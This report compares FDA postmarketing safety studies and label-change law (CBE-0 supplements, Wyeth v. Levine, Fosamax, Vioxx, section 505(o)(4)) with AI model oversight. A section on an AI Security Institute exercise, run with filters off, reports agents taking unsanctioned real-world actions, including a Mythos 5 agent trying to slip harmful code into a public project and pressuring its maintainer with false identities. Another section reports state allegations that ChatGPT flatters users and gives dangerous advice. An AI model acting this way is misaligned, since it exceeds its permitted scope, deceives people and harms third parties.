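The table includes studies required under several laws. At the end of fiscal year 2024, 885 safety requirements under section 505(o)(3) were open, and 218 of them, or 25 percent, were behind schedule. That total includes 334 studies that companies had not begun and did not yet have to begin. Without those, the share behind schedule rises to about 40 percent. Both percentages also count late studies as on schedule once their final reports arrive, because the FDA then moves them from "delayed" to "submitted."

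Some studies are late for good reasons, such as a shortage of willing patients. Patients who can get a drug from their own doctor may see little point in joining a trial where they might receive a placebo. The FDA also warns against comparing the number of late studies from year to year, because the set of open studies keeps changing.

The FDA announced the report on April 24, 2026, almost 19 months after the date of its data. Companies are sometimes late with their own updates too. Of the 750 annual status reports due in fiscal year 2024, the FDA did not receive 101 during the year.

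An independent study, *Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA*, tracked 338 pediatric study requirements for 166 drugs that the agency approved between 2011 and 2023. Of the 222 studies due by the end of 2024, companies completed only 24.3 percent by the original deadline. More than half of the 222 received extensions, which averaged 2.9 years. Ten years after approval, companies had completed 59.5 percent of the studies, when they should have completed 92 percent. The FDA's annual report treats an extended deadline for a pediatric study as the original one, which makes the delays look smaller than they were.

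Commitments can also be slow, despite the better completion figures. In *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics*, half of the new trials with public results took more than 65 months from the drug's approval to produce them. Of 22 trials with a known FDA deadline, 18 posted or published results after it, typically 13 months later. A company may have given the FDA its report earlier, so these figures are better evidence of how long doctors and outside researchers waited than of how many companies missed their deadlines.

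### From the opioid studies to new labels

Opioid painkillers show how long a required study can take to change a label. Many patients take them for months or years, but the FDA acknowledges that when it first approved OxyContin, it had no data to support long-term use in many of the groups that later received the drug.

Under section 505(o)(3), the FDA required the companies with new drug applications for extended-release and long-acting opioids to measure how often long-term users came to harm. The companies formed a consortium and carried out two studies, 3033-1 and 3033-2. FDA staff reviewed the protocols and statistical plans. The FDA described the results in a safety notice on July 31, 2025.

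Study 3033-1 recruited patients who had recently started long-term opioid use. It collected data from 2017 through 2021, and the analyses included 978 patients from one group and 1,244 from the other. Over 12 months of follow-up, about 22 percent newly reported misuse, which means taking the drug for a medical purpose but not as directed. About 9 percent newly reported abuse, which means taking it for its psychological or physical effects.

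The addiction rate depended heavily on the definition. Under standard psychiatric criteria, 3 to 6 percent of patients developed moderate or severe opioid use disorder during the year. Under modified criteria, which counted most symptoms only if the patient had a reason other than pain for taking the drug, the rate was 1 to 2 percent. The lower figure may be more accurate, because a patient who needs a higher dose for worsening pain can appear addicted under the standard criteria. But it may miss patients who say they are treating pain when they are partly treating a dependence.

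Study 3033-2 used insurance and death records for 220,249 patients who began long-term opioid use between 2006 and 2016. Within five years, an estimated 1.5 percent of patients at three of the four sites had an opioid overdose, compared with about 4 percent at the fourth, which covered Medicaid patients. Over the whole study, about 17 percent of first overdoses were fatal.

These estimates are rough. The records study lost track of about 80 percent of its patients and may have missed overdoses that bystanders reversed at home. It also excluded people who had overdosed in the previous nine months, who are probably at higher risk. But some of the overdoses it counted may have involved heroin or illicit fentanyl taken after the prescription had ended. Because both studies followed only people who had started long-term use, they could estimate how often harm occurred but not how much of it another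 treatment would have prevented.

The FDA took the results to two of its advisory committees in May 2025. On July 31 it announced it would require changes to the labels of opioid pain medicines. The new labels had to include the studies' estimates and put more emphasis on how dangerous high doses are and how the risks persist throughout treatment. They also had to drop the phrase "extended treatment period," which doctors could take to mean that evidence supported indefinite use. Bloomberg Law's *FDA Orders Opioid Safety Label Overhaul on Long-Term Risks* (2025) reported that companies had 30 days to submit revised labels.

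The FDA must have required the first study before recruitment began in 2017, so at least seven and a half years passed between the requirement and the announcement. Each patient was followed for only one year. More than three and a half years passed after data collection ended, and that time had to cover the analysis, the final report and the FDA's review. Some patients in the records study had started their prescriptions 19 years before the label changed.

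Doctors had some warning in the meantime, because the labels already mentioned addiction and overdose, but they had no estimate of how common these harms were among long-term users. They still don't know whether the pain relief from long-term use justifies the risk. The FDA has required a randomized trial to answer that question, but it removed the misleading phrase without waiting for the result.

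### Testing released AI models again

The closest AI equivalent to a required study is a new test of a model already on the market. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) regularly tests how well the most capable models can carry out cyberattacks. In July 2026 it ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models, including Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, both already released.

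As a trusted testing partner, AISI had more access than an ordinary customer and could switch off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests and actions. It also gave the models open internet access. The aim of the exercise was to compare a new simulated network with an existing one, not to find out whether the models would act against real people.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 actions, taken in 10 of the runs between July 25 and 28, that went beyond the task and affected, or could have affected, real people and organizations. In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the project's maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of harm. Scientific American also reported the figures and the test conditions.

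AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on July 28 and stopped all the runs within an hour. The institute published a summary and a technical report on August 4, the date given in Stratfor's *AI Agents Demonstrate Unsanctioned Deceptive Activity* (2026). The public therefore learned of the behavior seven days after staff discovered it and at most ten days after it began.

The number of runs was small. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2, in 1 of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their combined 44 runs. If AISI divided those runs about equally, each model had around nine, and by the same reasoning as for drug trials, nine runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above 28 percent. The runs also weren't fully independent, because some agents found and used accounts and files that earlier ones had left behind.

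The test conditions also limit what the results show about customers' use. Neither developer sells its model in the configuration AISI tested, and in some runs the instructions wrongly led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules. AISI is also unsure how well the agents understood that their actions were real. The closest drug equivalent is a laboratory study at doses higher than patients take. Such a study can reveal a hazard, but not how often it will occur in normal use. To estimate that, a tester would have to run the model many more times with its usual safeguards on.

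No one ordered AISI to run the test. It could switch off the filters because the developers trusted it to, and it chose the exercise, the number of runs and the publication date. It also investigated its own mistakes, though it plans an outside review by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Under section 505(o)(3), by contrast, the FDA can specify the question a study must answer, make the company pay for the study and set a deadline, although companies often miss it.

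AISI could report within days because the behavior appeared while the tests were running. A harm that builds up over months of chatbot use would take months to study, just as study 3033-1 had to follow each opioid patient for a year.

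## Adding a warning before the FDA agrees, and the lawsuits behind it

A drug company that finds good evidence of a new danger can warn doctors without waiting for a required study to end or for the FDA to approve the wording. It does this with a "changes being effected" supplement, usually called a CBE-0 because the company waits zero days after the FDA receives it. The Supreme Court has held that because companies can add a warning on their own, patients may sue them for failing to do so. This gives companies a strong legal reason to use the supplement.

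### Filing a CBE-0 supplement

A supplement is a filing that asks the FDA to accept a change to an approved drug or its label. Most label changes need a prior approval supplement, which means that the company can't use the new wording until the FDA agrees. The eCFR's *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA* contains the exceptions (an NDA is a new drug application). A company can file a CBE-0 supplement to:

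- add or strengthen a contraindication, warning, precaution or adverse reaction;
- add or strengthen a statement about abuse, dependence, psychological effects or overdose;
- add or strengthen a dosing instruction that is meant to make the drug safer to use;
- delete a false, misleading or unsupported claim about what the drug treats or how well it works;
- make any other label change that the FDA specifically asks it to file this way.

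Except for changes the FDA requests, all of these make the label more cautious. A company that wants to soften a warning needs approval first, even if later research has shown the warning was wrong. An unnecessary warning may discourage some patients from taking a useful drug while the FDA reviews the change, but removing a correct warning could lead to injuries before a reviewer noticed the mistake.

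Suppose a company's safety staff decide that three cases of liver failure meet the standard for a new warning and reveal a more severe risk than any the company has reported before. They write the warning and send the FDA a filing headed "Supplement—Changes Being Effected." The filing must list every change, explain the reasons in full, give the new label's effective date, and include the supporting data and 12 copies of the final printed label. The company may start shipping the drug with that label as soon as the FDA receives the filing. It must also promptly revise its advertising to match.

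| Route | Label changes it covers | When the company may use the new label |
|---|---|---|
| CBE-0 supplement | New or stronger safety information; removal of unsupported claims | When the FDA receives the filing |
| Prior approval supplement | Most other changes, including weaker warnings and new uses | After the FDA approves it |
| Annual report | Editorial corrections and similar minor changes | At once, with a note in the next annual report |

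A company that needs prior approval can ask for a faster review on public health grounds. Another version of the CBE supplement, mainly for moderate changes in manufacturing, gives the FDA 30 days to object before the company ships the changed product.

A CBE-0 supplement normally can't change the Highlights summary, so a doctor who reads only the summary may miss a new warning further down the label. A company also usually can't add a boxed warning this way, because Highlights must include a short version of any boxed warning. Most changes to the Medication Guide for patients also need prior approval. The FDA noted in its 2008 rule on these filings that it can waive the limit on Highlights or ask a company to update Highlights in the same filing.

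Some drugs have a risk management program, which the FDA must approve. If a new warning would require a change to the program, the company needs approval for the warning too. The FDA gave the example of a drug whose program requires regular liver tests. The company could strengthen the liver warning at once, as long as the program stayed the same.

The FDA reviews a CBE-0 supplement while the new label is already in use, and it can approve the wording, ask for changes or refuse it. If it refuses a manufacturing change, the regulation lets it order the company to stop distributing the affected product, but no similar provision covers labels. For a refused label, the FDA would have to rely on its general powers against misbranding, which cover any drug whose labeling is false or misleading. The agency considers that an unsubstantiated warning can be misleading, so a company that kept a refused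 warning would take a legal risk. It would normally have to restore the old text or negotiate a new version.

The regulation sets no deadline for this review. One commenter on the 2008 rule asked the FDA to respond fully in writing to every CBE supplement and explain its reasons, but the agency declined. Doctors may therefore be reading a warning that the FDA has neither accepted nor rejected.

### The 2008 limit to new information

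Long before 2008, the FDA allowed companies to add warnings before it had approved them. In August 2008 it wrote into the regulation that such changes must be based on newly acquired information. A company can't make one merely because it has changed its mind about old data. For example, if the FDA approves a warning after considering a set of liver cases, and the company later decides from the same cases that the wording is too mild, the company needs the FDA's approval before changing it.

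Without this limit, a company could reopen any wording the day after the FDA had settled it, though the company might be right to do so. Several commenters argued that companies know more about their products than the FDA does and should be free to revise a label whenever they learn something. The FDA replied that companies already had to act promptly on new risks, and that the rule only described the agency's existing practice.

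The rule also mattered for lawsuits, because the FDA's position in 2008 was that federal law barred any state lawsuit over a missing warning if the company had not met the standard for a CBE supplement. Narrowing the CBE route would therefore have meant fewer successful lawsuits. In June 2008, the government had sided with the manufacturer in a Supreme Court case on this question, and the Court heard arguments less than three months after the FDA issued the rule. Commenters who suspected that the rule was about more than paperwork therefore had some grounds.

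### Diana Levine's injury

Diana Levine, a professional musician, went to a clinic with a migraine on April 7, 2000. A physician assistant injected Phenergan, an anti-nausea drug made by Wyeth, directly into her vein, a method called IV push. The drug reached an artery and caused gangrene, and doctors amputated her right hand and then her forearm. The label warned that injection into an artery could lead to gangrene and amputation, but it had no specific warning about the risks of IV push, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). Evidence at the trial showed that doctors could almost entirely avoid the danger by using an IV drip, because the saline in a drip doesn't flow properly if the needle is in an artery.

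Levine brought a failure-to-warn claim, a state-law claim that a manufacturer did not adequately warn of a danger and that a better warning would have prevented the injury. Wyeth argued that federal law preempted her claim, meaning that it overrode the state's rules. Because the FDA had approved the Phenergan label, Wyeth said, the company could not have changed it to satisfy a Vermont jury without breaking federal law.

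Six of the nine justices ruled for Levine. The CBE route allowed Wyeth to add a stronger warning about IV push without waiting for approval, and there was no evidence that the FDA would eventually have rejected it. Wyeth could therefore have obeyed both state and federal law. The Court held that a manufacturer "bears responsibility for the content of its label at all times," even after the FDA has approved the label.

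The label's history made Wyeth's argument harder to accept. The FDA suggested different warnings about arterial injection in 1987, and Wyeth submitted a revised label with those warnings in 1988. The agency did not reply. In 1996 it told Wyeth to keep the current wording on arterial injection, without addressing the 1988 version, and in 1998 it approved an application Wyeth had filed 17 years earlier. The trial record contained evidence of at least 20 similar amputations since the 1960s. The trial court concluded that the FDA had given no more than passing attention to whether the label should warn against IV push.

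The 1996 instruction is the best evidence for Wyeth in this history, since it could be read as a refusal. But the FDA gave no sign that it had weighed IV push against the drip and decided that a warning would do more harm than good. Under the 2008 definition, a fresh analysis of the accumulated amputations could also have counted as new information if it showed a greater risk than Wyeth's earlier submissions had.

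Wyeth also argued that Levine's suit replaced the FDA's expert judgment with that of a lay jury. The FDA had made a similar argument in 2006, in the introduction to its new labeling rule. The Court gave the agency's view little weight because the FDA had not invited comments on this point and had reversed its long-held position without a reasoned explanation. The argument still has some merit, because a jury that sees one badly injured patient and none of the people the drug has helped may favor warnings that would frighten too many others. In Levine's case that risk was small, because a warning against IV push would have left doctors free to give the same drug by drip.

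There was evidence that the physician assistant had also made mistakes, giving more than the recommended dose and continuing after Levine complained of pain. The jury nevertheless found that an adequate warning would have prevented the injury. Companies learned that an approved label is no defense if they had the evidence and the legal means to improve it. A company that is unsure whether to file a CBE-0 supplement must now consider that a court may later ask why it didn't.

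### The gap for generic drugs

Generic manufacturers can't use the same route to change a label on their own. Federal law requires a generic drug to have essentially the same label as the brand-name drug it copies, so its manufacturer can file a CBE-0 supplement only to match wording already on the brand's label. About nine in ten US prescriptions are for generics.

Two women developed tardive dyskinesia, a severe movement disorder, after taking generic metoclopramide, a stomach medicine, for years. In PLIVA v. Mensing (2011), they argued that the manufacturers should have given a stronger warning. The Supreme Court ruled 5 to 4 that federal law barred their claims because the companies could not have changed the label on their own. The companies could have asked the FDA to strengthen the warning for both the brand and the generics, but the majority held that this was not enough because the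 label would have changed only if the FDA had agreed.

Mutual Pharmaceutical v. Bartlett (2013) extended the same reasoning. Karen Bartlett lost much of her skin in a reaction to generic sulindac, a painkiller, and won at trial on the theory that the drug's design made it unreasonably dangerous. The Supreme Court, again by 5 to 4, overturned the result because the manufacturer could not change the active ingredient without making a different drug, and could not change the label either. A lower court had reasoned that the company could have obeyed both federal and state law by no longer selling sulindac. The majority rejected this because a company can avoid almost any conflict between the two by leaving the market, so federal law would almost never override state law.

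Mondaq's *Supreme Court Grapples with Roundup* explains that *Wyeth* governs cases in which a manufacturer can update its own warning, while the two generic-drug decisions govern those in which federal law forbids it. Two patients with the same injury from the same active ingredient may therefore have different rights because one pharmacist dispensed the brand and the other a generic. Justice Thomas, who wrote the *PLIVA* opinion, acknowledged that this difference would make little sense to the women who had sued.

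The gap may also delay warnings. Once generics take over a market, the brand's manufacturer has fewer sales to protect and probably hears from fewer patients. The generic manufacturers must still send the FDA reports of harm, but they can't add a warning if those reports start to form a pattern.

In November 2013 the FDA proposed letting generic manufacturers file their own CBE-0 supplements. A generic's label could then have temporarily carried a warning that the brand's did not. The generic manufacturer would have sent its evidence to both the FDA and the brand's manufacturer, and the agency would have posted the change online while it decided on one wording for the brand and its generics.

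Generic manufacturers objected that identical drugs with different warnings would confuse doctors. They also expected higher costs, because patients could sue them as Levine had sued Wyeth if they were able to add warnings. The first objection was weaker, since the confusion would have ended when the FDA made its decision. A more serious problem is that a generic manufacturer may have only a small share of the market and no access to the original trial data, so it would often have to judge a risk from a fraction of the evidence. The FDA withdrew the proposal in December 2018, and the difference between brands and generics remains.

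### The Fosamax warning that the FDA refused

Under *Wyeth*, a company could still defeat a failure-to-warn claim with "clear evidence" that the FDA would have refused the warning. Merck tried to use this defense for its osteoporosis drug Fosamax.

Everyday activity causes tiny cracks in bone, which the body repairs by replacing old tissue. Fosamax slows the breakdown of old bone. This helps people with osteoporosis keep their bone density, but it may also prevent the cracks from healing. The thigh bone can then break completely under little or no force, which doctors call an atypical femoral fracture. According to the Supreme Court's opinion in Merck v. Albrecht (2019), available from FindLaw, Merck's scientists discussed this possibility as early as 1990 and 1991. Merck told the FDA about the theoretical risk, and the agency approved the drug in 1995 without a warning.

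Reports of these fractures followed. One doctor told Merck that hospital staff had started calling the injury the "Fosamax Fracture." Merck's own analysis of adverse event reports found a statistically significant incidence of femur fractures, and more cases appeared in medical journals. In 2008 Merck filed a prior approval supplement proposing to list low-energy thigh fractures as an adverse reaction and to discuss "stress fractures" at greater length under precautions.

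The FDA accepted the adverse reaction but refused the longer discussion. It wrote that stress fractures might not be clearly related to the atypical fractures in the medical literature, and it invited Merck to correct the problems and apply again. Merck instead withdrew the application, used the CBE route to add the adverse reaction, and left the precautions section unchanged. In 2009 a 70-year-old woman who had taken Fosamax for about ten years was turning to unlock her front door when she heard a pop and her left leg gave way. She later said she would not have taken the drug for so long if she had known of the risk.

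The warning appeared in 2011, after the FDA ordered it. Merck again proposed the term "stress fractures," and the FDA again refused. This time the agency explained that most doctors think of a stress fracture as a minor injury, so the term would understate the danger. The final text was three paragraphs long and used the word "atypical" five times.

More than 500 patients had sued by the time the case reached the Supreme Court. Merck argued that the 2008 refusal proved that it could not have added the warning. An appeals court had decided that a jury should determine whether the FDA would probably have refused. The Supreme Court disagreed. It held that this is a question for a judge, and that a company must show two things:

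- it fully informed the FDA of the reasons for the warning that state law required;
- the FDA told the company that it would not approve that warning.

This test gives a company a reason to send the FDA all its evidence. If the company holds back the worst data and the FDA then refuses a warning, it can't use the refusal as a defense. An informal remark by an FDA official isn't a defense either, because only an action within the agency's legal authority can override state law.

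The Supreme Court sent the case back to the lower courts without deciding whether Merck had met the test. The district court again found for Merck, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2025), a group that supported the company. In 2024 the appeals court reversed. Winston & Strawn's *Supreme Court Has a Chance to Re-Clarify Albrecht Impossibility Preemption Test* explains that the judges found the FDA's 2008 letter ambiguous. The agency might have thought the evidence too weak to link Fosamax to atypical fractures, or that "stress fractures" was the wrong name for the risk. The appeals court held that in a close case, a judge must choose the reading that lets the patients' claims go ahead.

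Merck asked the Supreme Court to review this ruling, but the Court declined on June 16, 2025, as Bloomberg Law's *Fosamax Warning Label Dispute Won't Get Renewed High Court Look* (2025) reported. This left the ruling in place for 1,046 cases, according to *U.S. Supreme Court Won't Review Fosamax MDL Ruling On Preemption* (Mealey's, 2025).

The Washington Legal Foundation argued that the appeals court had made the defense nearly impossible, because Merck could win only if the FDA's letter had no other possible meaning. Companies don't write the FDA's letters, so it is somewhat unfair to hold them liable for an unclear one. But Merck had an obvious way to resolve the ambiguity. The FDA had invited it to apply again, and a second application that named atypical fractures would have produced either a warning or a clear refusal.

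The ruling gives a company that wants a secure defense an incentive to propose every warning it can think of, in several versions, and wait for the FDA to refuse them. If companies did this, it would take up reviewers' time and could lengthen labels. But an unnecessary application does less harm than a company treating one unclear letter as permission to stop trying to add a warning.

### The Roundup decision

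On June 25, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled for Monsanto in another dispute over a missing warning, this one on the weedkiller Roundup. John Durnell claimed that Roundup had caused his non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer, and a Missouri jury found that Monsanto had failed to warn him. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had approved the label without requiring a cancer warning. The Court held 7–2 that federal pesticide law barred the claim, as the National Law Review's *SCOTUS Holds FIFRA Expressly Preempts State Law Failure to Warn Claims* reports.

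The case looks much like Levine's, but the federal pesticide statute, FIFRA, expressly forbids states from imposing labeling requirements that add to or differ from the federal ones. The Court treated a jury's demand for a cancer warning as such a requirement. Federal law on prescription drugs has no equivalent clause, and in *Wyeth* the Court took this as a sign that Congress had not meant to stop patients from suing.

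According to Mondaq, the government supported Monsanto at the hearing by comparing pesticides to generic drugs, since the EPA has no equivalent of the CBE route. Durnell's side replied that under the statute, EPA registration is only initial evidence that a label complies with the law. *Supreme Court Reinforces EPA's Primary Role in Pesticide Labeling* (2026) concludes that the decision is best understood as applying the pesticide statute's own clause. On that reading, brand-name drug companies still have the duty to update their labels that the Court described in *Wyeth*.

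### System cards and the lawsuits against OpenAI

An AI developer can amend a system card at any time. If its staff discover that a model gives dangerous medical advice, they can publish a warning the same day without meeting a standard of evidence or filing a form. They can soften or delete a warning just as easily, which a drug company can't do without the FDA's approval. No rule like the FDA's on Highlights requires developers to list and date the changes, so a reader who returns to a card may not be able to tell what is new unless the developer has chosen to keep a record.

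This freedom removes the defense that Merck and the generic manufacturers used. No federal agency approves system cards, so a developer can't claim that an agency prevented it from warning users. It may have other defenses, for example that the model didn't cause the harm or that product liability law doesn't cover a chatbot's answers. Congress could also pass a law that blocks claims under state law, as it did for pesticide labels.

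On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI in state courts. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that they accuse the company of misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety and failing to disclose known risks adequately. The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be too agreeable and to imitate compassion, and that the chatbot can reinforce delusions, give dangerous medical advice and encourage people to hurt themselves or others. Florida had filed a similar suit in June.

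The states also claim that OpenAI misled people into believing ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing, according to Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI*. If they can prove this, it would be a more direct criticism of the company's safety reporting than a complaint about any single bad answer.

Texas followed on October 23 by suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Announcing the suit, Attorney General Ken Paxton argued that language models can produce inaccurate or harmful information without users being told of the risk, and said that OpenAI had a responsibility to warn people (The Post Newspaper, *Attorney General Ken Paxton Sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*, 2026). Smalley (2026), in *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*, noted that Paxton was in a close Senate race and that trying to hold a chief executive personally liable in such a case is unusual.

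The claim about inaccuracy may be the weaker part of the Texas suit, because ChatGPT has long displayed a notice that it can make mistakes. But a parent would not learn from that notice that a chatbot might encourage a teenager's suicidal thoughts or agree with a user's delusions. Describing these risks more fully in a system card might not help much either. Doctors can pass on the relevant warnings in a drug label to their patients, but most people use ChatGPT without such an expert and could remain unaware of a risk that the developer had accurately disclosed.

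These are mainly consumer protection cases. Levine had to show that an adequate warning would have prevented her injury, but the states mainly argue that OpenAI deceived the public by making false statements or leaving out important facts. They may therefore be able to win without tracing any one person's injury to a missing warning. Families have sued separately, alleging that ChatGPT contributed to relatives' deaths, and those cases raise the harder question of cause.

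OpenAI has responded mostly by describing its safeguards. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors* lists reminders to take breaks, tools that estimate a user's age, and work with more than 170 mental health experts, which reduced inappropriate responses in sensitive conversations. In August the company introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, and Arab News notes that all the allegations in the eight states' suits may concern events before then. The states reply that it is far from clear that the current version is safer.

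A drug company has to warn patients because it can't repair tablets they have already taken home, whereas OpenAI can change ChatGPT for everyone at once. A successful repair protects people better than a warning they may never read, but the company can still be accused of not disclosing the problem. Someone who relied on the earlier version may still need to know what was wrong with it, particularly if they stopped taking medication or made another lasting decision on its advice.

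Texas has also asked for something close to the FDA's approval of new drugs. IBTimes UK's *Texas AG Accuses OpenAI of Failing to Protect Children* reports that the state wants a court-approved independent evaluator to review and approve each new OpenAI model before its release to Texas users. The evaluator would judge whether a model is safe enough to release, but that would not by itself create a duty to correct the system card when someone finds a new risk later.

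Other governments are considering how product liability should apply to AI after it is sold. On October 8, 2026, the Law Commission of England and Wales opened a consultation on treating AI systems as products and clarifying who is liable for defects that arise after supply, including through software updates. The consultation runs until January 14, 2027, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). As of November 24, 2026, no American court had decided the claims by Texas or the eight other states, according to the same review.

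## The FDA's 2007 power to order a label change

A company that knows of a new danger may decide not to warn about it, or may want milder wording than the FDA thinks is right. Until 2007, the FDA could only ask the company to change the label of a drug already on sale, and then negotiate. In its 2013 guidance on label changes, the FDA said that these negotiations were often long and that it had few ways to end them. Its options were impractical for adding a few sentences to a label. It could tell the public about the risk itself, or take enforcement action if it judged that the missing warning made the drug misbranded. It could also start proceedings to withdraw the drug's approval, but that would have taken the drug away from patients who were benefiting from it.

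### Twenty-two months over the Vioxx label

The FDA approved Vioxx (rofecoxib), a painkiller made by Merck, in May 1999. Its main attraction was that it seemed to cause fewer stomach ulcers than older drugs such as ibuprofen. About 5,000 patients had taken it in trials. Sandra Kweder, then deputy director of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, told a Senate committee in November 2004 that these trials had shown no increase in heart attacks or strokes. But David Graham, an FDA scientist, told the same committee about a Merck study from before the approval that found nearly seven times the risk of heart attack at a low dose (Graham, 2004, *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH*).

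After approval, Merck ran a trial called VIGOR to confirm the benefit to the stomach. About 8,000 patients with rheumatoid arthritis took either 50 mg of Vioxx or naproxen, an older painkiller. Heart attacks were five times as common in the Vioxx group. But the trial had no placebo group, because patients on a placebo would have had no pain relief. Researchers therefore could not tell from the results whether Vioxx was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them. Merck said naproxen was protective.

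According to *Opening Statement of U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley of Iowa* (Grassley, 2004), Merck completed VIGOR in March 2000 and sent the findings to the FDA in June. The FDA's outside advisers discussed them in February 2001, and the label changed on April 11, 2002, 22 months after the FDA received the findings. Merck marketed Vioxx aggressively throughout that time, while most doctors and patients knew little about the risk.

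Negotiation took up 14 of the 22 months. It began in February 2001, and each side rejected several of the other's proposals, according to KFF Health News' *FDA Asks Congress for More Authority Over Prescription Drug Warning Labels*. Merck could have added a stronger warning through a CBE-0 supplement without waiting for the FDA, but the FDA had no power to require it to.

The final label was a compromise. It described the higher rate of heart attacks compared with naproxen and advised against long-term use of the 50 mg dose. It also reported that a trial in Alzheimer's patients had found no extra heart risk compared with a placebo after 14 months. The changes appeared under precautions and in several other sections, but not in the "Warnings" section that labels had at the time.

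In September 2004, the board monitoring another long-term trial of Vioxx halted it. The patients, who were at risk of colon polyps, had more heart attacks and strokes on Vioxx than on a placebo, and the difference began at 18 months. The reassuring Alzheimer's figures on the label ended at 14 months. Merck withdrew the drug worldwide on September 30, after about 20 million Americans had reportedly taken it.

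At a Senate health committee hearing on March 1, 2005, Senator Edward Kennedy asked Kweder whether such a lapse could happen again. *Senate Hearing 109-67* records her reply that "the lapse from my perspective was the delay" in getting the risk into the label. She thought there was a further failure after the label changed, because doctors still did not have the risk at the front of their minds when they prescribed the drug. She also told the senators that once a drug was on the market, the FDA had no authority to tell a company "This is how your label has to look."

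Not everyone at the time thought the FDA needed more power. The drug industry's trade group considered the agency's existing authority over labels adequate. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA official, said that the agency used its existing powers poorly and that its proposed wording often improved after discussions with companies. Kweder herself said that negotiating the wording usually caused no problem, according to CBS News' *FDA Seeks Specific Vioxx Power*. But a power to end negotiations is most useful in the unusual case where they fail, and millions of people were taking Vioxx while the two sides argued.

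On September 27, 2007, the president signed the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act. The law gave the FDA the power to require studies and, under section 505(o)(4), to require label changes, with deadlines for the negotiation. The Vioxx case was one reason for the law and the best-known example of the delay that section 505(o)(4) was meant to prevent.

### From the FDA's letter to the company's reply

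The FDA set out its current procedure in the September 2025 draft guidance, with comments due by November 18 (Federal Register, 2025). The government's online guidance repository still listed it as a draft in August 2026, so the 2013 version remains the final guidance. The law sets the deadlines for companies, for the discussion and for an order, so they apply under either version, but the FDA's targets for approving labels are only goals.

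Section 505(o)(4) covers prescription drugs and biological products such as vaccines, but not over-the-counter drugs. A product that a company no longer sells stays covered until the FDA formally withdraws its approval. The section applies directly to a generic only if the brand-name original is off the market.

An FDA team from several specialties first reviews the evidence and recommends whether to require a label change. A senior official then decides and signs the notification letter, which describes the new safety information and usually includes the wording the FDA wants. The letter also normally names the source of the information, unless the source is another company's confidential data. In that case, the company receiving the letter may have to respond without knowing exactly where the evidence came from.

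The company has 30 calendar days from the date of the letter to respond. If it accepts the FDA's wording exactly, it may be able to file a CBE-0 supplement and start using the new label as soon as the FDA receives the supplement. If it wants different wording, it must file a prior approval supplement and wait for approval. It can also refuse to make any change and send a rebuttal statement. If it doesn't respond, it loses its right to a discussion, and the FDA can order the change immediately.

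If the FDA disagrees with the company's wording or rebuttal, the two sides have up to 30 days to discuss it, starting when the FDA receives the response. Within 15 days after the discussion ends, the FDA approves the label if the two sides agree on one, or can order the change if they don't. An order contains the exact wording, its place in the label and a brief explanation of why the company's response was inadequate. The company then has 15 days to file the ordered label as a CBE-0 supplement, or 5 days to appeal.

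A company that does neither breaks the law and faces the same shipping ban and fines as a company that is late with a required study. The FDA can also ask a court to order the drug seized.

### Two timelines

The table shows the latest day for each step if nobody asks for an extension or appeals.

| Step | Company accepts the FDA's wording | Company disputes the change to the end |
|---|---|---|
| FDA sends its letter | Day 0 | Day 0 |
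| Company responds | Day 30 | Day 30 |
| Discussion ends | No discussion needed | Day 60 |
| FDA approves or orders | Approval by about day 75 | Order by day 75 |
| Company files the ordered label | Not needed | Day 90 |
| FDA approves the ordered label | Not needed | About day 105 |
| New label is on the company's website | About day 85 | About day 115 |

In the draft guidance, the FDA aims to approve agreed wording within 45 days of receiving it. If the company refuses the change, an order is also due 45 days after its response, which allows 30 days for discussion and 15 more for the FDA to issue the order. In practice the agreed label can be in use much sooner, because a company that files a CBE-0 supplement on day 30 can use the label without waiting for approval. An ordered label can likewise be in use from day 90.

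The FDA's earlier target for agreed wording was 30 days, which would have meant approval by about day 60. The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), the trade group for many large drug companies, complained that the agency had not explained the increase. *Safety label guidance* (Al-Faruque, 2025) summarizes PhRMA's comments and those of several other groups.

A company that uses the full dispute process can delay posting the new label on its website by about 30 days compared with one that agrees. Merck and the FDA negotiated for 14 months. If the FDA had been able to send Merck a letter on March 1, 2001, soon after its advisers met, the new label would have been online by about June 24, 2001, even after a full dispute, assuming no extension. The label actually changed more than nine months after that date. The FDA could also have chosen the wording and insisted on placing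 it under warnings.

The deadlines would not have shortened the eight months between when the VIGOR results arrived and when the advisers met. The law requires the FDA to notify a company promptly once the agency decides that new information belongs in the label, but it sets no deadline for that decision. The law also could not have settled the argument over naproxen. The first clear comparison with a placebo came only in 2004, so the risk would still have been uncertain even if a warning had come sooner in 2001.

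### Extensions, appeals and generic copies

The FDA can extend the discussion if it decides that 30 days is not enough, for example because it needs to consider new evidence, consult outside advisers or resolve a disagreement among its own offices. Under the FDA's staff manual, *Safety Labeling Changes Under Section 505(o)(4) of the FD&C Act* (2019), an extension is generally limited to 30 days, and staff are supposed to consult a specialist team before granting another. One 30-day extension would move the end of a full dispute from about day 115 to day 145. The law sets no upper limit on extensions, so the timetable depends partly on how long the FDA is willing to continue the discussion.

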